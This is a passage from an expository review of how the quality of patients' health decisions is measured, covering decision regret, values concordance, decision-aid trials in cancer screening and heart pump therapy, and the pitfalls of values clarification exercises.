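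Researchers usually ask about satisfaction soon after the decision, when it can reveal that a patient felt rushed or ignored. It is much weaker evidence about the choice itself, because people can be satisfied because the doctor was kind or because they never learned what else was available. Satisfaction may also stay the same when other measures change. In *Impact of a Digital Decision Aid*, a trial with people in Hong Kong choosing between face-to-face and internet-based treatment for depression, decisional conflict fell more in the decision aid group, but satisfaction with the decision didn't differ between groups.

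### The Decision Regret Scale

The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute's *Decision Regret Scale* page defines regret as "distress or remorse" after a healthcare decision. The scale has five statements: the decision was right, it was wise, the person would choose the same again, they regret the choice, and it did them a lot of harm. Researchers reverse the scores for the regret and harm statements, so that 0 is always the most favourable answer and 100 the least, and then average all five.

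*Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues, 2003) tested the scale on four groups of patients who had made different decisions. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.81 and 0.92, so patients answered the scale's statements consistently. Regret was lower in people who were more satisfied with the decision (correlations of −0.40 to −0.60) and higher in people with more decisional conflict (0.31 to 0.52). Its correlation with overall quality of life was weaker, at about −0.26, which suggests that the scale measures more than general wellbeing.

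There is no agreed cut-off. Becerra-Perez and colleagues call scores of 5 to 25 mild regret and scores of 30 or more moderate to strong regret. Some possible sets of answers show what these labels can cover:

| Answers | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Most favourable to four statements, next most favourable to one | 5 | Mild |
| Most favourable to four, but strongly agrees that the choice did a lot of harm | 20 | Mild |
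| Next most favourable to all five | 25 | Mild |
| Next most favourable to four, neutral on one | 30 | Moderate to strong |

The person in the third row agreed that her decision was right and disagreed that she regrets it. The second row could describe the hill walker with the infected knee, who stands by her choice completely but scores 20 because that choice hurt her.

*People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, a Canadian survey of 1,373 people, reports regret in 84 percent, but this counts everyone who scored above 0. The average score of 28.8 is more worrying. It is well above the 11.7 that Becerra-Perez and colleagues found in family practice, probably in part because the survey asked about people's most difficult decision. A decision aid has little room to lower average scores that are already close to 12.

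### Regret as a form of later endorsement

Of the measures used in this field, regret comes closest to reflective endorsement, because it reflects whether people approve of a choice after living with it. But reflective endorsement also requires that the person is informed and has thought the matter through, and the regret scale measures neither. A patient who had knee surgery, for example, has to compare her experience of it with how she imagines her knee would have fared without it.

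Regret can also have more than one source. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making*, a review about preserving fertility before cancer treatment, distinguishes people who blame themselves for deciding badly from people who know that another choice would have turned out better. Only self-blame is a judgment on how the person chose. Buchanan, Summerville and colleagues (2016), in *The Regret Elements Scale*, separate the painful feeling of regret from the thought that one should have chosen differently. The thought matters more for testing whether people endorse their choice, since a person can feel terrible about a result and still believe the choice was right. The five-item Decision Regret Scale combines all of these in a single score.

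The outcome of the illness influences these judgments, even among people who did not make the decision. Shaffer and Hulsey (2009), in *Are patient decision aids effective?*, describe a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey in which people rated a decision as better, and the decision maker as more competent, when the outcome was good. They also cite a study in which anesthesiologists judged care to be less appropriate when the patient's injury was worse. Patients are probably no less influenced by outcomes when judging their own decisions. *Influential factors impacting treatment decision making and decision regret*, a review on prostate cancer, found that the main factors in regret included sexual, urinary and bowel problems after treatment, the type of treatment, and the patient's role in choosing it.

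Adaptation tends to reduce regret. Shaffer and Hulsey cite a 1978 study by David Sackett and George Torrance in which people with chronic conditions, including patients on dialysis, rated their quality of life higher than people without a chronic illness predicted. People generally underestimate how well they will adapt to a bad situation. If patients adapt to whatever treatment they get, most will report little regret, including those who would have been better off with the alternative.

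Adaptation is also a problem for the ratings that patients give before they choose. Suppose a man with early prostate cancer declines surgery because he expects incontinence to be unbearable. His choice matches his ratings, but the ratings depend on a forecast that may be wrong. Had he chosen surgery and become incontinent, he might have found it tolerable and later reported no regret. It isn't obvious which judgment should count. After surgery he would know what incontinence is like instead of having to guess, but he might also have lowered his standards, so that he calls a day good that he would once have called poor. The high rates of regret among men with side effects suggest that many don't adapt fully.

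People also defend choices they can't undo. Sepucha and colleagues mention differentiation and consolidation theory, which holds that people keep reinterpreting a decision after making it. Some researchers take this as a reason to measure regret later. Glyn Elwyn and Talya Miron-Shatz argued in 2010 for assessing the decision process before the outcome is known, because hindsight distorts later reports, particularly if things went badly. The two positions are compatible, since an early measure is better evidence of how the person decided, while a late one shows how they came to see the decision.

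Asking patients about regret may change their answers. *Unexpected Outcomes of Measuring Decision Regret* (Oman, Durand and colleagues, 2022) describes a breast cancer patient whose regret was hard to assess and who was affected by the questions.

### Following patients over time

To find out whether a good decision leads to less regret, researchers need to measure the quality of the decision first and the regret later. *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors*, a study of cancer patients fitted with devices for delivering drugs into a vein, measured decisional conflict and regret at the same time, after the procedure. The two were strongly associated, but the researchers warn that doubt remaining after a decision may be much the same as regret. *Factors influencing decision regret regarding placement of a PEG among substitute decision-makers*, a Japanese study of surrogates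 deciding about feeding tubes, avoided some of this overlap by including the conflict scale only in its first questionnaire.

Becerra-Perez and colleagues also measured conflict and regret separately, assessing conflict in 258 Canadian patients straight after a visit to a family doctor and telephoning two weeks later to ask about regret. Of the 50 patients with conflict scores of 25 or more, 22 percent had moderate to strong regret, compared with about 8 percent of the rest. However, among the 28 patients with this level of regret whose conflict scores were available, 17 had scored below 25. Observers also listened to recordings of the visits and rated how much the doctor involved the patient. These ratings had no clear relation to regret, but few doctors did much to involve patients, so the ratings varied little.

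This is evidence that early doubt predicts later regret, but not that low knowledge or a poor match between values and choice does. An earlier review of 59 studies by members of the same team found that the most often reported predictors of regret were decisional conflict, dissatisfaction with the decision, poor physical health outcomes and anxiety. Knowledge test scores and values concordance were not among them. The joint replacement study found that patients whose choice matched their values were more willing to make the same choice again, but it measured both at the same time, after the decision.

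The longest follow-up is of men treated for localized prostate cancer. Fifteen years later, those who reported having made an informed decision had less regret. But men who are content with how things went may be more likely to remember being well informed, and only a knowledge test from the time of the decision could show whether they were.

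## What randomized trials of decision aids found

Few randomized trials of decision aids have checked whether patients' choices fitted their values. The 2024 edition of Cochrane's review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* included 209 trials with 107,698 participants. The reviewers could pool results on knowledge from 107 of these trials, but results on informed, values-concordant choice from only 21, which had 9,377 participants, about 9 percent of the total.

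### The pooled results

The reviewers compared decision aids with usual care, which ranged from general information to nothing at all.

| Outcome | Effect of a decision aid | 95% confidence interval | Trials | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, values-concordant choice | Risk ratio 1.75 | 1.44 to 2.13 | 21 | Moderate |
| Knowledge (0 to 100) | 11.90 points higher | 10.60 to 13.19 | 107 | High |
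| Accurate risk perception | Risk ratio 1.94 | 1.61 to 2.34 | 25 | High |
| Feeling uninformed (0 to 100) | 10.02 points lower | 7.74 to 12.31 lower | 58 | High |
| Feeling unclear about values (0 to 100) | 7.86 points lower | 6.02 to 9.69 lower | 55 | High |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | Risk ratio 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.88 | 21 | High |
| Decision regret (0 to 100) | 1.23 points lower | 3.05 lower to 0.59 higher | 22 | High |

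On a ten-question test, 11.90 points is a little more than one extra correct answer. Each of the two results on decisional conflict is roughly equivalent to every patient moving one step on one of the subscale's three statements, for example from "agree" to "strongly agree". For regret, even the favourable end of the confidence interval is less than one step on one of the scale's five statements.

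The 2017 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* reported a higher risk ratio for concordant choice, 2.06, from only 10 trials with 4,626 participants, and the reviewers rated its certainty as low. The later estimate of 1.75 falls within the earlier confidence interval of 1.46 to 2.91, and the reviewers found effects in the same direction in older and newer trials, so the drop doesn't show that newer aids are worse. The added trials have mainly narrowed the confidence interval.

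The 2024 edition covers trials published up to March 2022. A later American trial of a breast surgery aid, by Schumacher and colleagues, found a difference in knowledge of only 3.5 points. Fewer than half of the patients offered the aid opened it, which is probably closer to ordinary clinic practice than a trial in which researchers make sure everyone gets the leaflet.

### Certainty ratings and blinding

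The reviewers rated certainty with GRADE, a system in which evidence from randomized trials starts at "high" and drops for problems such as bias, inconsistent results or wide confidence intervals. Cochrane's *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, a summary for the public, attributes the moderate rating for concordance to the small share of decision aid trials that had usable results. If researchers are more likely to measure or publish concordance when they expect a good result, the pooled figure will be too high. The reviewers couldn't rule this out, because the researchers in 100 of the 209 trials gave too little detail to judge whether they had reported everything they measured.

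A high rating for knowledge means the reviewers are confident about the size of the difference in test scores, but it isn't evidence that the tests included the right questions.

Blinding means keeping people unaware of which group a participant is in. This is difficult in decision aid trials because a patient will almost certainly notice a 30-page booklet, though researchers can avoid telling her that other participants got something different. The reviewers rated blinding of participants and staff as unclear in 161 trials because the reports didn't describe it well enough, so some of those trials may have blinded people properly.

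Poor blinding probably biases self-reports more than knowledge scores, and laboratory records of who took a test least of all. A patient who knows that she received the new leaflet may feel obliged to say that she feels informed, but that obligation can't help her answer a factual question correctly. An interviewer who knows which group each patient is in could still help one group, even on a knowledge test.

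### What the trials counted as concordance

Munro, Stacey and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing treatment and screening options congruent with values*, examined how trials in the 2014 edition of the Cochrane review had measured concordance. Only 18 of 115 trials had measured it. Eight used the MMIC, which combines knowledge, attitude and behaviour; seven used various other methods; and three didn't describe their method clearly. The eight MMIC trials gave a pooled risk ratio of 1.48 (confidence interval 1.01 to 2.16). Munro and colleagues could pool only three of the trials that used other methods, and these showed no significant effect.

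*Choosing Treatments Congruent with Values* (Munro, Stacey and colleagues, 2015), an earlier conference version, gives average rates of concordant choice for the 11 trials that reported them. The rate was 38.2 percent for people without an aid and 49.5 percent for people with one. Only 4 of the 18 trials found a significant difference.

These figures are poor evidence for Munro and colleagues' conclusion that patients struggle to make choices that fit their values, though the conclusion may be true. Under the MMIC, a woman who wants a test and has it is not counted as making an informed choice if she fails the knowledge test, so a low rate can simply mean that few people passed. The lowest rate among the control groups was 12.2 percent. An Australian trial of bowel cancer screening reported the same rate of informed choice in its control group, although 63 percent of that group had acted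 in line with their attitude.

The 2017 Cochrane review also combined MMIC trials with trials that used other measures. Its ratio of 2.06 could therefore reflect better knowledge, better matching or both, as probably could the 1.75 in the 2024 edition. Separating these effects requires going back to trials that published their counts.

### Bowel screening for people with little schooling

Smith, Trevena and colleagues reported the Australian trial in *A decision aid to support informed choices about bowel cancer screening*. In 2008 they drew names at random from the electoral roll in disadvantaged parts of New South Wales and telephoned people aged 55 to 64. They enrolled 572 who had no qualification beyond a certificate for four years of high school or a trade certificate. Everyone received a kit in the post for a faecal occult blood test, which looks for traces of blood in a stool sample.

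A third of the participants received the government's booklet, which described the benefit of screening as a cut of "up to one third" in the risk of dying from bowel cancer. The rest received a decision aid consisting of a booklet in plain language, a DVD and a worksheet on values. The aid showed the outcomes for 1,000 people screened every two years for a decade, including deaths prevented, cancers missed and false alarms. Half of the decision aid group also got a list of questions to ask a doctor, but only one person used it, and the researchers analysed the two halves together.

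Interviewers telephoned participants two weeks later to test their knowledge and ask about their attitudes, and a laboratory recorded who returned the kit within three months. The interviewers knew which group each person was in, although they read from a script and the statistical analysis was blinded.

The knowledge test had 12 marks, 4 for concepts, such as understanding that screening can miss a cancer, and 8 for numbers. Both groups scored about 3.5 out of 4 on concepts. On numbers, the decision aid group averaged 2.93 out of 8 and the control group 0.58. With a pass mark of 6 out of 12, 56 percent of the decision aid group had adequate knowledge, compared with 19 percent of the control group. Almost all of the difference came from figures such as the number of deaths that screening prevents, which the government booklet gave only as a relative reduction.

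In the decision aid group, 34 percent of people made an informed choice, compared with 12 percent in the comparison group. Raising the pass mark to 9 left the gap almost unchanged, at 20 percentage points. Fewer people in the decision aid group had a positive attitude to screening (51 percent compared with 65 percent), and fewer did the test (59 percent compared with 75 percent).

Smith and colleagues published all eight cells of the MMIC, so we can count how many people's behaviour matched their attitude, regardless of their knowledge. Behaviour matched attitude for 212 of 357 people (59 percent) in the decision aid group and 108 of 172 (63 percent) in the control group. The rate of matching was therefore no higher with the decision aid, even though the rate of informed choice was nearly three times as high.

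Chance agreement was higher in the control group, because that group viewed the test more favourably and was more likely to take it. If attitude and behaviour had been unrelated, they would still have matched in about 58 percent of the control group and 50 percent of the decision aid group. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.12 in the control group and 0.18 in the decision aid group. Both values are as low as in the first 42 women to answer the MMIC, and the difference between them is too small to support much of a conclusion.

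The cut-off for attitude probably explains part of this result. As in the first MMIC study, the cut-off was the sample median, here 27 on a scale from 6 to 30, so even the decision aid group's average of 26.4 counted as negative. The timing of the interview introduced a bias in the other direction, because 232 of the 341 people who did the test had finished it before the interviewer asked what they thought of it.

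### A similar trial in Germany

Steckelberg, Hülfenhaus and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of evidence based risk information on “informed choice”*, tested a 38-page brochure on bowel cancer screening with 1,577 members of a German health insurance scheme, aged 50 to 75. The brochure described the benefits and harms of the occult blood test, colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a camera) and not being screened, and came with two optional web modules. The control group received the national screening programme's official leaflet, which contained no figures on individual risk or benefit. The staff who sent out the questionnaires and entered the data didn't know who was in which group.

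After six weeks, participants answered eight knowledge questions and rated their attitude toward screening. At six months they reported whether they had been screened or planned to be. In the brochure group, 60 percent had good knowledge, defined as at least four correct answers, compared with 16 percent of the control group. Forty-four percent of the brochure group made an informed choice, compared with 13 percent of the control group. Attitudes were very positive in both groups (93 and 97 percent), and 72 or 73 percent of each group had been screened or planned to be.

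As in Australia, the brochure mostly taught people numbers. About 80 percent of each group knew which disease the blood test looks for. Both groups were also asked how many fewer people in 1,000 would die of bowel cancer if they were screened regularly from the age of 50. In the brochure group, 39 percent chose the right answer, 1 or 2, compared with 4 percent of the control group, who had never been given the figure. The result shows that a brochure sent by post, without counselling, can teach a fact like this to a substantial minority of readers, who still remember it six weeks later.

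The weakest part of this trial is the measure of behaviour. The screening intervals were too long for the researchers to wait for everyone's next appointment, so they counted a plan to be tested as equivalent to a test. Insurance records show that in the six months after the mailing, 17 or 18 percent of each group had an occult blood test and 3 or 4 percent had a colonoscopy, so many of the choices counted as informed were intentions.

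The participants were also unusual. Of the nearly 8,000 people the researchers wrote to, those who agreed to take part were more likely to have been screened in the previous three years than those who declined.

### Telling women about overdiagnosis

In 2014, Hersch, Barratt and colleagues enrolled 879 Australian women aged 48 to 50, who were approaching the age for breast screening, in the trial reported in *Use of a decision aid including information on overdetection*. Both groups received a decision aid that covered deaths prevented and false alarms. The intervention group's version also explained and quantified overdiagnosis. Because everyone received an aid, the researchers could keep both the women and the interviewers from knowing who was in which group, which makes this the best blinded of these trials.

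The interviewers telephoned about three weeks later and measured knowledge, attitude and intention to be screened. More of the women who had read about overdiagnosis had adequate knowledge (29 percent compared with 17) and made an informed choice (24 percent compared with 15). The gap in informed choice widened from 9 to 31 percentage points when the researchers no longer required women to know the numbers. Fewer of the women who had read about overdiagnosis had a positive attitude to screening (69 percent compared with 83), and fewer intended to be screened (74 percent compared with 87).

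The gain in informed choice was smaller than in the two bowel screening trials. Better blinding may explain some of the difference, but so may the control group's materials, which were a proper decision aid lacking only one topic.

### How much of the gain comes from knowledge

The rate of informed choice on the MMIC is the product of two proportions:

informed choice = share with good knowledge × share of those people whose choice fits their attitude

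All three screening trials published enough data to calculate both figures. Those for Hersch and colleagues are approximate because a few women answered the knowledge questions but not all of the attitude questions.

| Trial and group | Good knowledge | Of those, choice fits attitude | Informed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues, government booklet | 19% | 63% | 12% |
| Smith and colleagues, decision aid | 56% | 60% | 34% |
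| Steckelberg and colleagues, official leaflet | 16% | 79% | 13% |
| Steckelberg and colleagues, brochure | 60% | 74% | 44% |
| Hersch and colleagues, aid without overdiagnosis | 17% | 89% | 15% |
| Hersch and colleagues, aid with overdiagnosis | 29% | 81% | 24% |

In all three trials, the share of people whose choice fit their attitude was slightly lower with the new material than in the control group, so better knowledge accounts for the entire gain in informed choice. If that share had stayed at the control group's level and only knowledge had risen, informed choice would have reached 35 percent in the Australian bowel trial, 47 percent in the German one and 26 percent in the breast screening trial, slightly more than it actually did in each.

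These three drops don't mean that the new material made people worse at acting on their attitudes. Each is small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is also no longer randomized, because it covers only people who passed the knowledge test, and the aid changed who passed. The few who passed after reading the official leaflet may have been unusually interested in the subject, with firmer views and more determination to act on them. Comparing whole groups avoids this problem. Of the three trials, only the Australian bowel trial has the counts needed to do this, and matching was about the same in both its groups.

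The MMIC would have been poor at detecting an improvement in matching anyway. In the German control group, 16 percent had good knowledge and 13 percent made an informed choice. An aid that brought every choice into line with the person's attitude but taught nothing would have raised informed choice by only 3 percentage points. Knowledge had far more room to improve, from 16 percent towards 100. When few people pass the knowledge test, the MMIC rate is close to a second measure of knowledge.

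### When choices already match

Agreement between choices and values can also be so high without a decision aid that there is little room for improvement. *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* (Wong, Asim and colleagues, 2023) reviewed eight trials of digital aids for pregnant women. Only one, a Dutch trial (Beulen and colleagues, 2016), had measured whether women's choices were consistent with their values. They were consistent for 94.2 percent of the women with the aid and 92.7 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

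A perfect aid could have raised that rate, 92.7 percent, by only 7.3 percentage points, a risk ratio of 1.08. The pooled ratio of 1.75 can't apply here because it would put the rate above 100 percent. It can apply only where the starting rate is below about 57 percent, which is much more likely in a trial that requires patients to be knowledgeable as well as to choose in line with their values. Whether an aid seems to improve concordance a great deal or not at all can therefore depend on how the researchers defined it.

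The aids in Wong and colleagues' review raised knowledge by 0.77 standard deviations when researchers tested women straight away, but by only 0.15 when they tested them later. The two figures come from different trials, so forgetting may not fully explain the difference. If forgetting explains much of the difference, a trial that tests knowledge on the same day will report more informed choices than one that waits, even if the women decided equally well.

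### Heart pumps

The DECIDE-LVAD trial measured knowledge and concordance separately and found better concordance. Allen, McIlvennan and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy*, studied 248 Americans with severe heart failure who couldn't have a transplant. Their doctors were considering a left ventricular assist device, an implanted pump that takes over part of the heart's work. The pump can prolong life, but it requires major surgery, a caregiver and permanent dependence on a machine, and complications are common.

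All six hospitals began with their usual teaching materials, which often included the manufacturer's, and switched to the new approach at randomly assigned times. The new approach was a 26-minute video, an eight-page pamphlet and a short course for staff on supporting patients' decisions. This design suits an intervention that retrains a whole team, though it can't separate the effect of the aid from that of the training.

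Patients took a ten-question test before and after their teaching session. Scores rose from 59.5 to 64.9 percent with the usual materials and from 59.1 to 70.0 percent with the new ones. A month later the two groups scored about the same.

The researchers measured patients' values on a single scale from 1 to 10. A score of 1 meant wanting every chance of a longer life, even if it required major surgery and reliance on a device, and 10 meant accepting an earlier death to avoid both. They then calculated the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between this score and the treatment the patient reported choosing. One month after enrolment, the correlation was 0.17 with the usual materials and 0.48 with the new ones. The confidence interval for the difference was 0.05 to 0.45.

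This is better evidence of improved matching than any of the screening trials offer, partly because the calculation doesn't include knowledge. But the scale's wording comes close to naming the pump, so it has the same weakness as asking women whether a screening test is a good thing. Patients also gave the score and reported their choice in the same survey, and some may have adjusted one to fit the other. In the usual-care group, 92 percent wanted the pump and only about eight of the patients who answered had turned it down, too few for their values to explain much. With the new materials, 61 percent wanted it, so there was more variation in choices that values could explain.

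Randomizing six hospitals also left differences between the groups. By chance, the hospital that implanted the most pumps spent the longest in the usual-care period, and the one that implanted the fewest spent the longest with the new materials. Patients in the usual-care period were also more likely to be hospitalized when they enrolled. The result held when the researchers removed one hospital at a time and when they analyzed only hospitalized patients. Missing answers may be a larger problem, since 23 percent of the usual-care group and 30 percent of the other group didn't complete the one-month survey, often because they had died.

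By six months, 83 percent of the usual-care group and 52 percent of the intervention group had received a pump. The correlation between patients' values and the treatment they received was 0.27 in the usual-care group and 0.26 in the intervention group. If the researchers had measured concordance only by the treatment received, as Sepucha's definition of decision quality requires, they would have concluded that the intervention had no effect on it. Allen and colleagues point out that medical eligibility and having a caregiver also determine who gets a pump. The medical team ruled out 24 percent of patients with the new materials, compared with 8 percent before.

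Decisional conflict didn't differ between the groups. The researchers had predicted this because they thought facing a life-threatening decision honestly might be upsetting. Average regret at six months was higher with the new materials than with the usual ones (19.1 versus 12.1), though the difference could be due to chance.

### Whether informed people choose differently

Concordance can stay steady even when many people change their decisions. In the Australian bowel screening trial, positive attitudes fell by 14 percentage points and screening by 16. In the breast screening trial, positive attitudes fell by 14 points and intentions to screen by 13. Attitudes and choices fell together, so concordance stayed about the same, and reporting it alone would not have shown the change.

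Because participants in the bowel trial were randomly assigned to a booklet, the 16-point gap suggests that at least 16 in 100 would have done the test after reading the government's version but not after reading the decision aid. The figure could be higher, since others might have done the test only after reading the decision aid. So what these participants preferred after reading the standard information was often a poor guide to what they would have preferred with more information.

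Other trials found no such shift. In Germany, screening rates hardly differed between the groups. *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice*, an Italian trial of breast screening, compared an interactive aid with a standard web brochure. With the aid, 43.9 percent of women made an informed choice and 38.3 percent were aware of overdiagnosis, compared with 36.9 and 25.2 percent with the brochure. Attendance was nearly the same, at 84 percent with the aid and 83 percent with the brochure. Only 1,001 of the 2,119 women who entered the trial completed it, and those who stayed may have been more committed to screening than those who left.

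Smith and colleagues suggest that bowel screening was still new in Australia, so fewer people had made up their minds. Their participants also had the kit at home and could leave it unused without refusing anyone in person. Steckelberg and colleagues think that strong support for cancer screening in Germany may have led people to dismiss information that conflicted with it. If so, some of the Germans who could repeat the figures correctly didn't use them in deciding, and their choices would still have counted as informed on the MMIC.

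The 2017 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* shows that aids made people more likely to choose some options and less likely to choose others. Fewer people with an aid chose a blood test for prostate cancer (risk ratio 0.88), and more people with diabetes chose to start a new medicine (1.65). Fewer also chose major elective surgery (0.86), although the confidence interval for that result just reached 1. For most other decisions about tests and screening, the reviewers found no difference in what people chose.

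## Exercises that clarify values and how they affect the measurement

Decision aids teach people facts, but the screening trials gave little sign that the aids bring choices closer to people's values. Many aids include a values clarification method, an exercise meant to do this by helping patients work out which attributes matter most to them. Researchers usually test the exercise by comparing an aid that includes it with the same aid without it. The results can be hard to interpret because the exercise and the measure of values concordance may use the same ratings.

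### The main kinds of exercise

The simplest exercise is a list of pros and cons. A woman considering a knee replacement might write "less pain on the stairs" on one side and "three months off my feet" on the other, then mark the points that matter to her. Of the 61 exercises reviewed in the 2013 edition of *Clarifying Values*, 46 percent worked this way. A list is quick to make, but it doesn't show how the two sides compare.

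In a rating exercise, patients give each attribute a number, such as 9 out of 10 for pain relief and 8 for a quick recovery. They can rate everything highly, whereas ranking makes them put the attributes in order. In the lung cancer experiment by Yılmaz and colleagues, one group ranked six attributes of treatment, including side effects and certainty that the treatment had worked. Ranking doesn't show how much more one attribute matters than another, but dividing a fixed number of points among the attributes does.

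In conjoint analysis, people judge whole packages of attributes instead of single ones. Another group in the lung cancer experiment saw 12 pairs of unnamed treatments. One treatment might have a high certainty of success but several side effects, some severe, while the other had a low certainty of success but almost no side effects. Participants marked on a nine-point scale how strongly they preferred one to the other, and software used their answers to estimate how much each attribute mattered. Discrete-choice experiments are similar, except that people pick one package each time.

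Some exercises use a decision-analytic model to calculate which option fits the user's answers. Bansback, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Development and preliminary user testing of the DCIDA*, describe one that uses a weighted sum like those some researchers use to score concordance. Users set the weights by moving sliders that divide a pie chart among the attributes, then rate each option on each attribute. The program adds up the weighted ratings and preselects the option with the highest total, though users can pick another. It also puts the attributes the user cares about most at the top of the summary, in wider rows. At least a quarter of the 20 healthy volunteers who tried it changed their preferred option. They had all used an ordinary decision aid first, so some might have changed their minds on a second look anyway.

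### The 2021 meta-analysis

The 2021 edition of *Clarifying Values*, led by Holly Witteman, covers 33 articles describing trials of 43 exercises. Most of the trials compared an exercise with no exercise, or with a description of the options that left readers to work out their own values.

Only 11 trials reported how many people made choices that conflicted with their stated values. On average, the exercises lowered the risk of such a choice by 4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 6). About 25 people would therefore have to do an exercise for one more of them to choose in line with their values. This result is more specific than the risk ratio of 1.75 for whole decision aids, which probably also reflects better knowledge.

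Decision-analytic models led to more values-concordant choices than the other types of exercise. Across 14 trials, values clarification exercises also lowered decisional conflict by 0.20 standard deviations, with no significant difference between types.

The evidence for models is narrow despite the number of trials. In the review's summaries of individual trials, the only exercises credited with increasing values concordance come from a set of experiments that Witteman also led, all about the same imaginary cancer decision. Another model, tested with 407 parents deciding whether to have a child vaccinated against flu, had no effect on concordance. The reviewers acknowledge that hypothetical decisions heavily influenced their main findings, although they found no difference when they compared real and hypothetical decisions. They also couldn't tell whether the increased concordance reflected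 informed values, because some trials hadn't measured knowledge.

### Eleven strategies for one cancer decision

In *What Helps People Make Values-Congruent Medical Decisions?*, Witteman, Julien and colleagues (2020) tested 11 strategies in six online experiments with 1,346, 456, 840, 1,178, 841 and 2,033 American adults. Participants imagined that they had colon cancer and had to choose between two operations.

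*Can avoidance of complications lead to biased healthcare decisions?* describes an earlier version of this choice. Both operations cure 80 in 100 patients without complications. With the first, another 4 are cured but have a complication, such as chronic diarrhoea or a colostomy (an opening in the abdomen through which stool passes into a bag), and 16 die of the cancer. With the second, nobody has these complications, but 20 die. A patient who would rather live with any of the complications than die should choose the first operation. Some people choose the second, perhaps because the list of complications frightens them.

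In the largest of the six experiments, participants first said whether they would rather die or have a colostomy. They then chose between an operation with a 4 percent chance of a colostomy and one with an extra 4 percent chance of death. Some did an exercise before choosing.

| Exercise before choosing | Choice conflicted with earlier answer |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Rating scales | 23% |
| Dividing points, or a model showing the best match | 17 to 18% |
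| Dividing points and a model | 14% |

Across the experiments, pros-and-cons lists and rating scales lowered decisional conflict but did not make choices more concordant with people's values. Models that showed people which option matched their values improved concordance, and they also lowered conflict in the experiments that measured it. Witteman and colleagues conclude that decisional conflict is not a substitute for values concordance, and that more than half of the exercises in common use are of types that did not improve concordance.

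This is good evidence that people can feel surer without choosing more consistently, but weaker evidence about decisions such as a knee replacement. Anyone who prefers a colostomy to death can work out the matching operation from that preference alone, so the models may have succeeded by correcting an error in reasoning. Choosing between pain relief and a quick recovery involves a trade-off, which a model can get wrong if the patient's ratings are inaccurate. Witteman and colleagues used an imaginary decision for ethical reasons, because they thought some strategies might lead people to choose badly.

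### Conjoint analysis for lung cancer

Yılmaz and colleagues randomly assigned 282 participants to a conjoint exercise, a ranking exercise or no exercise. All three groups read the same information about surgery and targeted radiotherapy. The conjoint group then saw which attributes mattered most to them, but not which treatment fitted best.

Conjoint analysis didn't make people feel clearer about their values. Average clarity scores, out of 100, were 81 with conjoint analysis, 85 with ranking and 82 with no exercise, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Scores were already high without an exercise, which left little room for improvement. Decisional conflict didn't differ significantly either. In an exploratory analysis, the conjoint exercise seemed to lower conflict in people who were less comfortable with numbers and raise it in those who were more comfortable. One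 might expect the opposite from such an abstract task.

With conjoint analysis, the odds that a participant's preferred treatment matched their values were about 2.4 times as high as with no exercise and 1.9 times as high as with ranking. The participants never saw which treatment matched their answers, so they can't simply have followed a suggestion.

However, the researchers didn't measure concordance the same way in every group, because they worked out the expected treatment from conjoint results in the conjoint group and from rankings in the other two. The conjoint exercise may have helped people choose, or it may just have been better than a ranking at measuring what they already wanted. The comparison would have been fairer if all three groups had completed the same ranking task and been scored by it. The researchers also hadn't planned this analysis.

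The exercise also changed which treatment people preferred. On a scale from 0 for surgery to 10 for radiotherapy, the average was 5.0 in the conjoint group and 6.3 in the group with no exercise. One sentence in the paper's results calls this a shift towards radiotherapy, but on this scale it is a shift towards surgery. Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that the conjoint task may have made surgery's main benefit, greater certainty that the treatment had worked, more obvious to some participants. If so, the task did more than reveal the values people already had.

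### When the exercise and the measure use the same ratings

The 2021 edition of *Clarifying Values* cautions that the success of decision-analytic models may reflect "similarities between the process and the outcome". A model uses a patient's ratings to calculate which option fits her best, then suggests that option to her. If researchers score her choice using the same ratings and formula, she can get a match just by accepting the suggestion, even if she gave her ratings at random.

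An invented example shows how far the score can differ from the real benefit. Suppose 100 people each choose between two options, and without help 75 of them would pick the one that suits them better. Some people's ratings point to the option that suits them less well, though these people are as good as the others at choosing unaided. With the model, everyone takes the option it suggests.

| | Ratings wrong for 20 people | Ratings wrong for 40 people |
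|---|---|---|
| Choice matches ratings, no model | 65 | 55 |
| Choice matches ratings, with model | 100 | 100 |
| Choice truly suits the person, no model | 75 | 75 |
| Choice truly suits the person, with model | 80 | 60 |

In the first column, the concordance score rises by 35 points, but only five more people choose well. In the second, the score rises by 45 points and 15 fewer people choose well. The model helps only if the ratings are right for more than 75 people, the number who would choose well on their own. The score can't show whether they are, because it treats the ratings as correct.

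The benefit is most likely to be real when patients know what they want but have trouble seeing which option provides it, as in the colon cancer choice. Decisions with a long list of rare side effects are similar. Bansback and colleagues say such lists can scare patients away from a treatment that would suit them. A model can give each side effect the small weight the patient thinks it deserves.

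A rise in measured concordance is more likely to be an artefact when the ratings leave out something that matters to the patient, such as a woman's duties in caring for her disabled husband. If she followed a model's suggestion to have surgery, her choice would be counted as a match instead of a mismatch, even though refusing was the better decision for her. Patients may also follow a suggestion because they take it for medical advice.

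Preselecting the best match adds to the measurement problem, because a patient who accepts the default without thinking counts as having made a concordant choice. Bansback and colleagues deliberately used a default to nudge people overwhelmed by information, and note that critics have called more overt recommendations paternalistic. Yılmaz and colleagues warn that showing people which treatment fits their answers may steer them too much.

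A suggestion can help even when the patient rejects it. Witteman, Gavaruzzi and colleagues compare this to tossing a coin and noticing whether you are pleased or disappointed with the result, in their 2016 review *Effects of Design Features of Explicit Values Clarification Methods*. A patient who sees that surgery is her best match, feels dismayed and turns it down may have learned what she wants. A concordance score based on her original ratings would count her choice as a failure.

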